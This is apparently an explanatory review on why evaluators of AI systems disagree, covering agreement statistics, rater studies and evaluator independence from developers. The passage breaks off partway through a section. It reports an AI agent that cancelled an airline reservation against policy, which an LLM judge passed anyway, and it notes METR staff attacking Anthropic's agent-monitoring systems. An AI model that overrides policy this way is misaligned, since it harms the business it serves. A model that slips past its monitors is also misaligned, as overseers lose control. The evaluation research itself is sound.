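# Disagreement among evaluators of AI systems and the independence of evaluators from developers

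## Who evaluates AI systems, and how agreement and independence are defined

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do and how safely it behaves. Developers, the companies and groups that build AI systems, use the results when deciding whether to release a model, and customers and regulators use them when deciding whether to rely on one. An evaluator may be a person, an organisation, a test program or another AI model. Evaluators often disagree about the same system, sometimes about a single conversation.

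*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a conversation in which a customer of a simulated airline asked an AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, to cancel a reservation. The airline's policy did not allow the cancellation, but the agent cancelled anyway. A test program compared the airline's database with the correct final state and failed the agent, while a second language model read the transcript, which ended politely and smoothly, and passed the agent.

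How much weight an evaluation's verdict deserves depends partly on how often two evaluation methods agree, and whether they agree more often than chance would produce. It also depends on the evaluator's relationship to the developer. A favourable report from a firm that the developer chose and paid may be accurate, but readers have to allow for the chance that an unfavourable one would not have been published. In September 2026, two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges similar to an employee's. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of that work.

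### The kinds of evaluator

Developers usually evaluate their own AI systems first. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes internal teams that assess a model's dangerous capabilities and the measures meant to contain them, with outsiders confirming or supplementing the work where appropriate. Under Anthropic's safety policy, for example, the company's staff run capability and alignment evaluations, and external parties join in "as appropriate". In-house evaluators have the best access to the relevant material, and the US telecommunications agency NTIA, in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), judged their practices more mature than those of outsiders at the time. It added that companies often keep their results private and may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would.

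A third-party evaluation is one carried out by an organisation other than the developer, regardless of who pays for it. It is also a commissioned evaluation if the developer asked for it, paid for it or made it possible by granting special access. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). In an embedded assessment, the evaluator works inside the company with access close to that of its employees.

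Other outsiders need no invitation. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, sent 90 invented mental-health prompts to each of four models through the interfaces that any paying customer can use, and asked three psychiatrists to rate the 360 replies. Government institutes form another group. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, the institutes of Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing while Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

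Scores come from people or from software. Developers pay raters to compare pairs of answers, then train models on the raters' preferences. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors vote for the better of two answers. An automatic test, such as the database comparison in the airline example, applies a fixed rule. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an AI system's outputs, such as the transcript reader in the same example.

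These categories overlap because an organisation is responsible for an evaluation, while raters, tests or judges do the scoring. METR, a government institute or the developer can all use an LLM judge. Disagreement over scores mostly arises between scorers. Questions of independence are mostly about the organisation, though it also chooses the scorers.

Some evaluators produce no scores of their own. A researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who posts on the forum LessWrong as Buck, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute generate facts when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. The two tasks require different skills. They also differ in how exposed the evaluator is to the developer's influence, because a reviewer starts from facts that somebody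 else selected.

### How raters arrive at a score

Raters need a rubric to score open-ended answers, with written criteria and a scale. Jafari and colleagues had psychiatrists score each reply on eight factors of safety and quality. Raters can interpret even a careful rubric differently, so many teams hold a calibration session, in which raters score practice items and compare their reasons before the real work or between rounds. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) surveyed 89 AI models for geographic data, and its raters first scored a sample of 20. They disagreed most about how easily a user could obtain and run a model, though always between two neighbouring levels of the scale, and they discussed these disagreements before scoring the rest.

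Adjudication comes afterwards and settles the items on which raters still differ, by discussion, by a senior rater's decision or by a vote. It usually yields a reference label, the score that everyone then treats as correct. Im's procedure shows how much human work sits behind one. Two annotators independently labelled 120 customer-service conversations, answering three yes-or-no questions about each: whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it kept to the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or to leave it alone. They could not see any automatic verdict. After the first round they met to agree on a criterion for policy compliance and judged that question again. They still disagreed somewhere in 62 conversations, which they resolved in a further meeting, with a written justification for every decision. An evaluator that matches such a label has matched the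 outcome of that process, including whatever the two people had in common. (One was Im and the other a colleague at the same organisation, which Im lists as a threat to the study's validity.)

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same score. It flatters them when one score is very common. Two raters who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always, even if neither has read the answers. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

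kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is the agreement we would expect if each rater kept their overall pass rate but assigned passes and fails at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Suppose two raters judge 100 answers. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they split on the other 10, with each rater failing five that the other passed. Their raw agreement is 0.90. Each rater passed 90 answers, so if they gave verdicts at random at that rate, both would pass an answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82. The raters' agreement exceeds chance by 0.08 out of a possible 0.18, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

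Now suppose that both raters pass 45 answers, both fail 45, and they disagree on the other 10, with each rater passing 5 of them. Raw agreement is again 0.90. Each rater has passed half the answers, so chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80.

Gwet's AC1, by the statistician Kilem Gwet, has the same form as kappa but uses a different estimate of chance agreement. With two labels, that estimate is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average pass rate. *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, a paper on kappa's behaviour with lopsided labels, notes that this estimate can never exceed 0.5. In the lopsided example, it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82, or about 0.88.

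| | Both pass | Both fail | Split | Raw agreement | Chance (kappa) | Kappa | Chance (AC1) | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided answers | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Balanced answers | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

When the two raters have equal pass rates, as here, the chance-agreement figures for kappa and AC1 add up to 1. Both are 0.5 when the labels are evenly split. As one label becomes more common, kappa's figure rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0. The survey of geospatial models includes extreme examples. On one attribute, the raters agreed about 13 of 14 models and kappa was 0.00, which is what the formula gives if one rater gave every model the same score and the other gave that score to all but one. On another attribute, they agreed about all 14, and the survey again reported a kappa of 0.00. Strictly, kappa is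 undefined there, because the raters used only one score and the formula divides zero by zero.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa's calculation of chance unrealistically treats every rating as if the rater had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is very hard to reach, with any measure, when the items hardly differ. On that view, a kappa of 0.44 is informative because it reflects both how few opportunities the sample gave the raters to show that they can tell a fail from a pass and how poorly they did on those.

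The counts in the example support this. In the lopsided set, at least one rater failed 15 answers, and both failed only 5 of those. In the balanced set, at least one rater failed 55 answers, and both failed 45 of them. Someone who wants to know whether the raters can find the dangerous answers needs the one-in-three figure for the lopsided set, and no one would suspect it from 90% raw agreement or an AC1 of 0.88. Lopsided labels are common in safety work. *AdversaBench* (2026), on automated attacks against language models, calls adversarial testing of a weak model an extreme version of the problem.

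AC1 can still be useful. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), a paper on agreement coefficients, cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa when many raters gave yes-or-no verdicts. It also cites a warning from Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being measured. A study that reports only AC1 on lopsided data may be honest, but readers should look for the counts.

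### More raters, finer scales and the customary thresholds

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort items into categories. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more raters, several kinds of scale and missing scores. It compares the disagreement among raters on the same item with the disagreement that would appear if all the scores were shuffled across all the items. An alpha of 1 means no disagreement, 0 means as much as in the shuffled data, and a negative value means more. On an ordered scale, a one-point difference counts as less disagreement than a four-point difference.

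The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or leftover noise. It has several versions, which can give different results. If one rater is always exactly a point stricter than another, the gap lowers an ICC for absolute agreement but does not affect one for consistency. An ICC can also describe a single rater or the average of several, and it is higher for the average because individual errors partly cancel. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people rated language models' replies day by day as a user's delusions grew. On the main outcome, the same scores gave an ICC of 0.82 for a single rater and 0.95 for the average of all four.

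Like kappa, alpha and the ICC are sensitive to items that hardly vary. In the delusion study, four models never left the lowest stage of the main outcome. Alpha was negative for these four, although the raters agreed most about them.

Researchers commonly describe such numbers in words. Landis and Koch's bands label kappa values slight (up to 0.20), fair (up to 0.40), moderate (up to 0.60), substantial (up to 0.80) and almost perfect (above 0.80). Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands are arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *AdversaBench* calls a kappa of 0.70 "moderate", while on their scale it is "substantial". The bands do not apply to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable. For alpha, the usual thresholds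 are 0.67 for acceptable and 0.80 for reliable.

Medical researchers choose freely among several scales for interpreting the ICC. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* follows Koo and Li, who set the boundaries at 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, on the repair of heel fractures, follows Cicchetti, who set them at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75. *Digital physiotherapy assessment vs conventional face-to-face physiotherapy assessment* lists a third source, which treats values under 0.70 as unacceptable. One of the lesser outcomes in the delusion study had a single-rater ICC of 0.62, which is moderate on Koo and Li's scale, good on Cicchetti's and unacceptable on the third. Because these cut-offs are conventions, readers learn very little from a claim of "good agreement" without the coefficient, its version and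 its margin of error.

### Reliability and validity

All these coefficients describe reliability, which is how far measurements agree when the conditions are the same. Reliability is separate from validity, which is whether the scores track what they are supposed to measure. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

The distinction is especially important for LLM judges because their verdicts are so consistent. Im's judge scored each of 2,160 conversations twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, yet it agreed with the database test on only 56.2% of them. This consistency rules out random variation in the judge's verdicts as the explanation for the gap, but it doesn't show which method is right. Im needed the human labels to determine that.

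*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) combined 11 models with different prompts, views of the conversation and scoring rules into 880 automatic raters, and applied them to 189 interviews. The choice of rater accounted for more of the variation in scores than the patient did. These raters scored people, but a team that scores AI outputs with a single judge also risks getting results that depend more on the judge than on the outputs.

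The standard remedy is to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network, which joins government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, also warns that automated evaluations tend to measure what a machine can easily score rather than what the evaluator wanted to know. The check also depends on the quality of the human judgements. If experts disagree because they hold different views of what a good answer is, as Jafari and colleagues conclude about the psychiatrists they studied, there may be no single correct score for an automated judge to match.

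### What independence consists of

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their infrastructure. In practice, this depends on who pays the evaluator, who selects it, who grants access, who controls publication, and what the evaluator's staff and funders stand to gain. An arrangement can be sound in some of these respects and weak in others.

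The company that pays an evaluator usually also chooses it. Kalkar and colleagues see the danger in this combination, because when developers can shop around, evaluators have a reason to be lenient in the hope of repeat business. But payment and selection can be separated. Britain's financial regulator can order an expert review of a bank and appoint the reviewer itself, while the bank still pays. Rules that require independence sometimes don't cover selection. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, cites a New York City proposal that required "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" for automated hiring tools but included no process for choosing or vetting the auditor.

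A developer that controls access to its system can influence an evaluation even when no money changes hands. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish evaluations that a company opts into from those it commissions and pays for, but note that the company sets the terms of both. It can limit what evaluators see or give them too little time. Researchers who use public interfaces avoid most of these restrictions, but they see only what customers see and can still lose their accounts. Relying on others for infrastructure also limits independence, though less directly. Among the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, funding or model access behind them were at most partially independent.

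Editorial control is the power to decide what a report says and whether it is published. A redaction right lets the developer remove non-public information. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrow redaction right and leave editorial control with the evaluator, who should also tell readers whether the redactions matter to the conclusions. Actual contracts vary. Buck discusses reports of the form "based on private facts, things look ok", which leave out the facts their conclusions rest on. Such a report may be the only way to learn anything about a company's internal systems, but readers cannot check its reasoning and have to trust that the evaluator is independent.

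The interests of staff and funders are the hardest to identify. Owning shares in the developer is a clear conflict, and Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that bars anyone who holds them, or whose close family does, from taking part. Conflicts arising from careers and friendships are harder to judge. The pool of qualified people is small, and evaluators and developers' employees often share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. Evaluators also differ in how much they depend on developers. Buck says that Redwood could carry on if it lost its official relationships with developers, whereas an organisation that depends on privileged access could not. An evaluator with no ties to the developer may still want an unfavourable result because they are convinced that AI is dangerous.

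Agreement between evaluators is also weaker evidence when they share ties to a developer. If the developer selects the documents that two evaluators both use, they may agree because of that selection. A high kappa does not show whether this is the reason or whether the facts led them to the same conclusion.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have had longer to define independence. The *Code of Ethics* (2026) of ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, requires auditors to have two kinds. Independence of mind means that no influence compromises the auditor's professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised. This imagined third party need not be an accountant,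 but knows enough to assess the matter and weighs all the facts that the auditor knew or should have known.

The code sorts the threats to an auditor's judgement into five kinds, each of which has a counterpart in AI evaluation. A self-interest threat comes from fees or shareholdings. A self-review threat arises when a firm assesses safeguards it helped design. An advocacy threat arises when an evaluator promotes the developer's case in public. A familiarity threat grows during a long or close relationship, such as months of work in a developer's offices. An intimidation threat can come from the fear of losing the client or access to the developer's systems.

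Neither kind of independence guarantees the other. An evaluator that owns shares in a developer fails the test of appearance even if it judges the developer's model fairly, and one with no visible ties may pass the test and still be biased. Outsiders cannot inspect a state of mind, so in practice they judge appearance from the contract, the shareholdings, and the record of what the developer was allowed to cut. The accountants' test assumes an informed observer, so outsiders cannot apply it when the terms of an evaluation are secret.

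## Studies in which several people rate the same AI outputs

Two evaluators can disagree even when neither has any tie to the developer. To measure how much a score depends on who gave it, researchers have several people score the same outputs separately, using the same rubric. These studies cannot show which rater is right, and their agreement coefficients depend heavily on which outputs the researchers chose.

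### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues found very low agreement among raters in their mental-health study. They wrote prompts around ten dangers, such as a reply that supports suicidal thoughts, plays along with a delusion or punishes behaviour typical of ADHD. They varied how severe the user's condition was and how openly the user described it, with three levels of each, which gave nine prompts per danger. In the most open version of a prompt about alcohol, the user admits to drinking far more than ever and doing badly at work. In the most guarded version, the user mentions only a more elaborate after-work routine, hard mornings and odd looks from a spouse. They tested GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2.

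The three psychiatrists first held a 90-minute calibration session. Each then scored all the replies alone, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on each factor, without knowing which model wrote each reply. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each of them for 45 to 60 minutes.

| Factor | ICC, single rater | Krippendorff's alpha | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
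| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
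| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.147 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

The pooled ICC of 0.269 means that only about 27% of the variation in scores comes from differences between the replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores improves reliability, but the ICC of the average is still only 0.223 to 0.556, depending on the factor. Raters A and C differed sharply on boundaries, the factor for how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI and points the user to a professional. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%), while rater A gave a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s.

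The researchers compared the ten dangers by mean absolute deviation, the average distance between a reply's three scores and their mean. Scores of 4, 4 and 3 give a deviation of 0.44, and scores of 5, 4 and 3 give 0.67. Disagreement was highest on replies that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602), support suicidal thoughts (0.598), support self-harm (0.566) or collude with delusions (0.564). The other six dangers ranged from 0.461, for ADHD, to 0.495. According to the study's abstract, disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but in its table hallucinations rank first, 0.004 above suicidal thoughts.

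In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Rater A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and largely passed replies that could not. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and so failed safe replies that were cold enough to make someone close the chat. Rater C stressed the user's culture and stage of development, and expected an AI that cannot know these things to state its limits. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three were applying coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, that an average of their scores represents none of them, and that further calibration or adjudication would probably not have helped.

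### How much of that conclusion holds

The study had only three raters, so one person represents each outlook. The researchers chose the three to differ in specialty and theoretical orientation, and used the interviews to explain patterns they had already found in the scores. The narrow margin around the pooled ICC (0.245 to 0.293) does not show how three other psychiatrists would have scored. The researchers present the study only as an existence proof, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

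Consistent differences in strictness between raters also lower the ICCs in the table, which measure absolute agreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the consistency version as well, because a value higher than the absolute-agreement ICC indicates a systematic difference between raters. Jafari and colleagues report only absolute agreement.

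A constant difference between raters can even push alpha below zero. Suppose that two raters give every reply a 4 and a third gives every reply a 2. Squared differences between scores for the same reply average 2.67. Squared differences between scores drawn at random from the whole pool average only 1.78, because some draws compare a rater with themselves. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2.67/1.78, or −0.5, even though none of the raters is responding to the replies. Jafari and colleagues interpret the −0.203 for boundaries as a sign that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low. They also point out that when rater A gave a 4, rater C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But rater C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so the 96% is weak evidence about how C responded to the replies that A liked.

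Differences in strictness can't explain all of the disagreement. The three raters' averages were closest on active listening, where the highest and lowest were only 0.40 points apart, but the ICC was still below 0.30. On boundaries, adding 1.5 points to each of rater C's scores would close the gap in averages, but C's scores would still barely vary from one reply to another.

The ICC may also have been low because the replies were so similar in quality. Apart from rater C's scores for boundaries and empathy, every average in the table lies between 3.5 and 4.8. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* reports an ICC of −0.123 for a model that both raters (themselves AI models) had scored near the top of the scale, and explains that this does not mean agreement was worse than chance. The psychiatrists typically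 disagreed by about one point on a five-point scale, which is enough to make one psychiatrist's ranking of these replies unreliable. It doesn't show that they would have disagreed about a reply that told a suicidal user what dose would be lethal, since few of the replies were nearly that bad.

The study's description of rater C also conflicts with its printed rubric, in which a 5 for severity of harm means no foreseeable harm. Rater C gave the highest scores of the three raters on both harm factors, and so apparently found the replies the least dangerous. Jafari and colleagues took those high scores to mean more harm, and describe a psychiatrist who found the replies both more harmful and less therapeutic than the others did. If the raters used the rubric as printed, rater C thought the replies were mostly harmless but lacking in warmth and disclaimers.

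The boundaries rubric is ambiguous. Level 2 is "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and level 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a referral where one is warranted. A reply that recommends seeing a professional and doesn't overstep, but has no disclaimer, fits neither level. Rater C reported giving high grades only when the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI. Rater A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues call this disagreement an irreducible conflict of values. They may be right, but separate yes-or-no questions about the disclaimer, the referral and the overstepping would have shown whether the two raters disagreed about anything other than how much a missing disclaimer matters.

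The finding about high-stakes replies is better supported by the individual replies than by the averages. Seven of the ten replies with the most disagreement concerned suicide or self-harm, although those two dangers account for only a fifth of all replies. The averages for suicide and ADHD differ by only 0.137 points, and the p-value of 0.022 is modest evidence when ten dangers allow 45 such comparisons.

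The study shows that one psychiatrist's score on this rubric poorly predicted another's, that raters A and C applied clearly different standards to disclaimers, and that the largest disagreements were mostly about suicide and self-harm. It does not establish that differing values caused the disagreement, or that psychiatrists in general would disagree in the same way.

### Studies with higher agreement

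Other clinicians have agreed much more closely on replies about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians judged 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users at different levels of risk. Three of the six independently rated each conversation on five dimensions of safety, and alpha was 0.77. All three gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases.

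The six clinicians worked from a form with 30 concrete items, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when this was needed. They rated each dimension by the most serious fault they found. They had training and a calibration session, and received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. All six worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the rubric. If a clinician saw no sign of risk, the form automatically marked the remaining four dimensions "not relevant", so a single shared judgement could count as five agreements.

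Agreement was far lower with an earlier version of the same rubric. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that clinicians' ratings matched in only 36% of cases on whether the chatbot took appropriate action, and in 48% on how well it detected risk. The developers partly blamed the limited training they had given, and then clarified the rubric. Because both the training and the rubric changed between the two studies, the improvement cannot be credited to either one alone.

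Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, studied how models behave under pressure, for example whether a model stands by its criticism of a flawed business plan when the user insists on having startup experience. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, the research-participant company where Petrova and Burden work, rated 50 conversations on a five-point scale, with five raters for each. Alpha was 0.73. Raters disagreed most about borderline cases, where the standard deviation was 1.01 points, compared with 0.67 for passes and 0.33 for failures. The limited room for scores to spread near either end of the scale doesn't explain why raters disagreed so much less about failures than about passes.

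The choice of conversations also helped. Petrova and Burden had used an AI judge's scores to pick 12 clear passes, 8 clear failures and 30 borderline cases, a much wider range of quality than the psychiatrists saw.

The highest figure for agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.979, comes from *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an AI system that drafts legal answers. Two law-trained annotators scored the correctness of 120 answers. A weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Here the weight is the square of the difference between the two scores, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5.

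That weighting makes the result depend heavily on how the scores are distributed. Suppose two raters give identical scores to 80 of 100 answers and differ by one point on the other 20. If the first rater's scores are half 1s and half 5s, weighted kappa is about 0.97. If both raters use only 4s and 5s, in equal numbers, kappa is 0.60. The legal answers resembled the first case. An AI judge gave 99 of the 120 a 1 or a 5, partly because its rubric allows only those two scores for yes-or-no questions, and the annotators' scores mostly matched.

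The annotators did agree well, though. They also labelled 148 claims as supported, partly supported, unsupported or wrongly cited, and chose the same label 88.5% of the time, with an unweighted kappa of 0.846.

Several differences help to explain why agreement was so much higher in these studies than among the psychiatrists. The legal annotators could check each answer against a reference answer and each claim against a cited passage. The suicide-risk clinicians had their 30 items, and Petrova and Burden's raters had a written list of good and bad behaviours for every scenario. The psychiatrists judged qualities such as empathy on a general scale, with no correct answer to consult.

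Being on the same team may also have contributed to high agreement. Spring Health's clinicians shared an employer, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their two annotators, both collaborators on the project, may have shared expectations. In such cases, high agreement partly reflects a common reading of the rubric that outsiders might not share. But raters don't have to be on the same team to agree closely, since Petrova and Burden recruited theirs from outside.

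Comparisons within a single study are better evidence of how criteria affect agreement, because the raters and outputs stay the same. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians scored an AI triage tool on 13 dimensions from 1 to 6. They gave identical scores 90% of the time for medical jargon but only 25% for the accuracy of the diagnosis. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared checklists written for a particular case with general ratings of a consultation. The checklists, whose items were scored 0, 1 or 2, gave fairly consistent rankings of the human doctors and AI systems when a second actor played the patient. Some of the general ratings, such as how clearly the doctor or system explained things, did not. Concrete wording therefore seems to help, but the triage result suggests that its benefit may be limited. Even for a seemingly factual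 question such as whether a diagnosis is accurate, clinicians without an agreed answer may have to make the diagnosis themselves before they can score the tool's.

Agreement figures can depend as much on how agreement is defined as on the raters. Across all dimensions, the two triage clinicians gave identical scores 48.7% of the time and scores within one point 88.8% of the time. In *DIYHealth Suite* (2026), five raters ranked six answers to each health question. Most pairs of raters had a kappa above 0.6, but the calculation counted ranks one place apart as agreement. By that definition, two people ranking at random would agree on 44% of answers. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but the calculation still excludes every disagreement over which of two neighbouring answers is better.

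### GDPval and HealthBench

OpenAI has published two widely used tests that rely on expert judgement. One of these, GDPval, consists of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal memo or a sales forecast. Graders from the relevant occupation compared the models' work with a human professional's without being told which was which (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *GDPval*). Each comparison took over an hour on average. A preference for the model scored 1, a tie 0.5 and a preference for the human 0. Agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their scores, so if one chose a tie and the other chose a winner, their agreement was 0.5. Average agreement was 70.8%.

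The 70.8% agreement rate is not corrected for chance. If graders split their votes evenly between model and human and never declared a tie, they would agree half the time by chance, and 70.8% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa and alpha less suitable because the scores are ordered, although both measures have versions for ordered scores.

Agreement was also higher on weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Chance accounts for some of that. Two graders who each voted at random, choosing the human's work 80% of the time, would agree 68% of the time. Even so, the pattern suggests that raw agreement on tests like this will fall as models approach the human standard, when small differences in the win rate begin to matter.

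In HealthBench, physicians decide whether an AI system's answer to a health question meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalyses 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. According to the paper, OpenAI reported agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%. In the reanalysis, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which implies raw agreement of 77.5%. OpenAI's range seems to be lower because its measure gives the rarer "not met" decisions the same weight as "met" decisions. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so random decisions at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.37. In both of OpenAI's tests, experts agree clearly more often than they would by chance, but well below the level researchers usually require of reliable labels.

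Borgohain and Mariathas also broke down the variation by source. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% and the criterion for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. They attribute this remainder to noise in the physicians' judgement, but that overstates the noise. Their model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers that the physicians agreed about. A disagreement rate of 22.5% implies that roughly 60% of the total variation is disagreement over the same case. This is still a large share, and very little of it comes from some physicians being generally more lenient than others.

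*ClinConsensus* (2026) presents a test of medical answers in Chinese that follows the HealthBench format. It compared a group of 90 physicians, mostly residents, with 45 more senior ones on 250 cases, and describes their agreement as "substantial but non-uniform".

### Four sources of disagreement

Slips, strictness, ambiguous rubrics and differing values can all produce the same kappa, but they show up differently in the data.

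A slip is a misreading, a lapse of attention or a score that the same person would not give on another day. Slips have no consistent direction, so averaging more ratings reduces their effect. They show up when a rater gives the same output different scores on two occasions. Neither the psychiatrists nor the HealthBench physicians rated anything twice, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement came from slips. The share could be large, because Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

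A strict rater scores every output lower than a lenient rater does, by about the same amount, but puts the outputs in much the same order. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that this consistent difference does little harm when researchers only want the highest-ranked faces, but matters when they want every face above a fixed score. Similarly, strict and lenient raters may rank five AI models identically and still disagree about which are safe enough to release.

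When a rubric is ambiguous, disagreement tends to concentrate on particular criteria or on outputs that fall between two levels of the scale. When raters explain their scores, it becomes clear that they were answering different questions. Missing or unclear information has a similar effect. HealthBench physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was unclear, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. They disagreed on only 13.4% of cases in which the medicine itself was unsettled. The best test of whether ambiguity or missing information caused a disagreement is to rewrite the criterion or supply the missing facts and see whether the scores converge. These changes may not resolve much disagreement, since the categories of uncertainty in HealthBench explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

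Differing values are the hardest to establish as a cause of disagreement. When values differ, raters agree about what a reply contains but not about how good it is, and a clearer rubric does not bring their scores together. Each rater also leans consistently in one direction, but only on certain issues, which distinguishes differing values from general strictness. Rater C in the psychiatrists' study fits this last part of the description, since this rater was much harsher than the others on disclaimers and empathy but more generous on harm. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether this came from a conviction about what AI systems owe their users or from a literal reading of level 2. Distinguishing the two would have required clarifying the rubric and collecting a second round of scores.

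Raters can also give the same score for different reasons. Cotoranu (2026), in *Beyond Agreement*, compared the written justifications that two cybersecurity experts and two language models gave for their ratings of 71 short explanations. The experts' justifications varied more than the models', even when the experts had given the same rating. Petrova and Burden asked their raters to mark which good and bad behaviours they had seen, and compared the majority's choices with those of an AI judge. The judge's scores were usually close to the human average, but its choices overlapped only moderately with the majority's on good behaviours (an F1 score of 0.69, where 0 is no overlap and 1 is a perfect match) and little on bad ones (0.11). Two evaluators who both give a model a low score may therefore be objecting to different faults, and a developer who fixes one fault may satisfy only one evaluator.

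## Studies that compare people, automatic tests and LLM judges

People, test programs and LLM judges often work from different evidence, unlike raters who share a rubric, who usually read the same output. They can therefore disagree even when each has applied its own criteria correctly. A study that runs several kinds of evaluator on the same outputs and also collects human labels can measure how much the evaluators disagree and which one comes closest to the human labels.

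### Four evaluators and one cancelled reservation

Im had two OpenAI models act as customer-service agents on 90 tasks, 50 for an airline and 40 for a shop, and repeated the tasks to get the 2,160 conversations. Four automatic evaluators then scored every conversation. The example of the reservation that the agent cancelled against the airline's policy shows what information each evaluator had.

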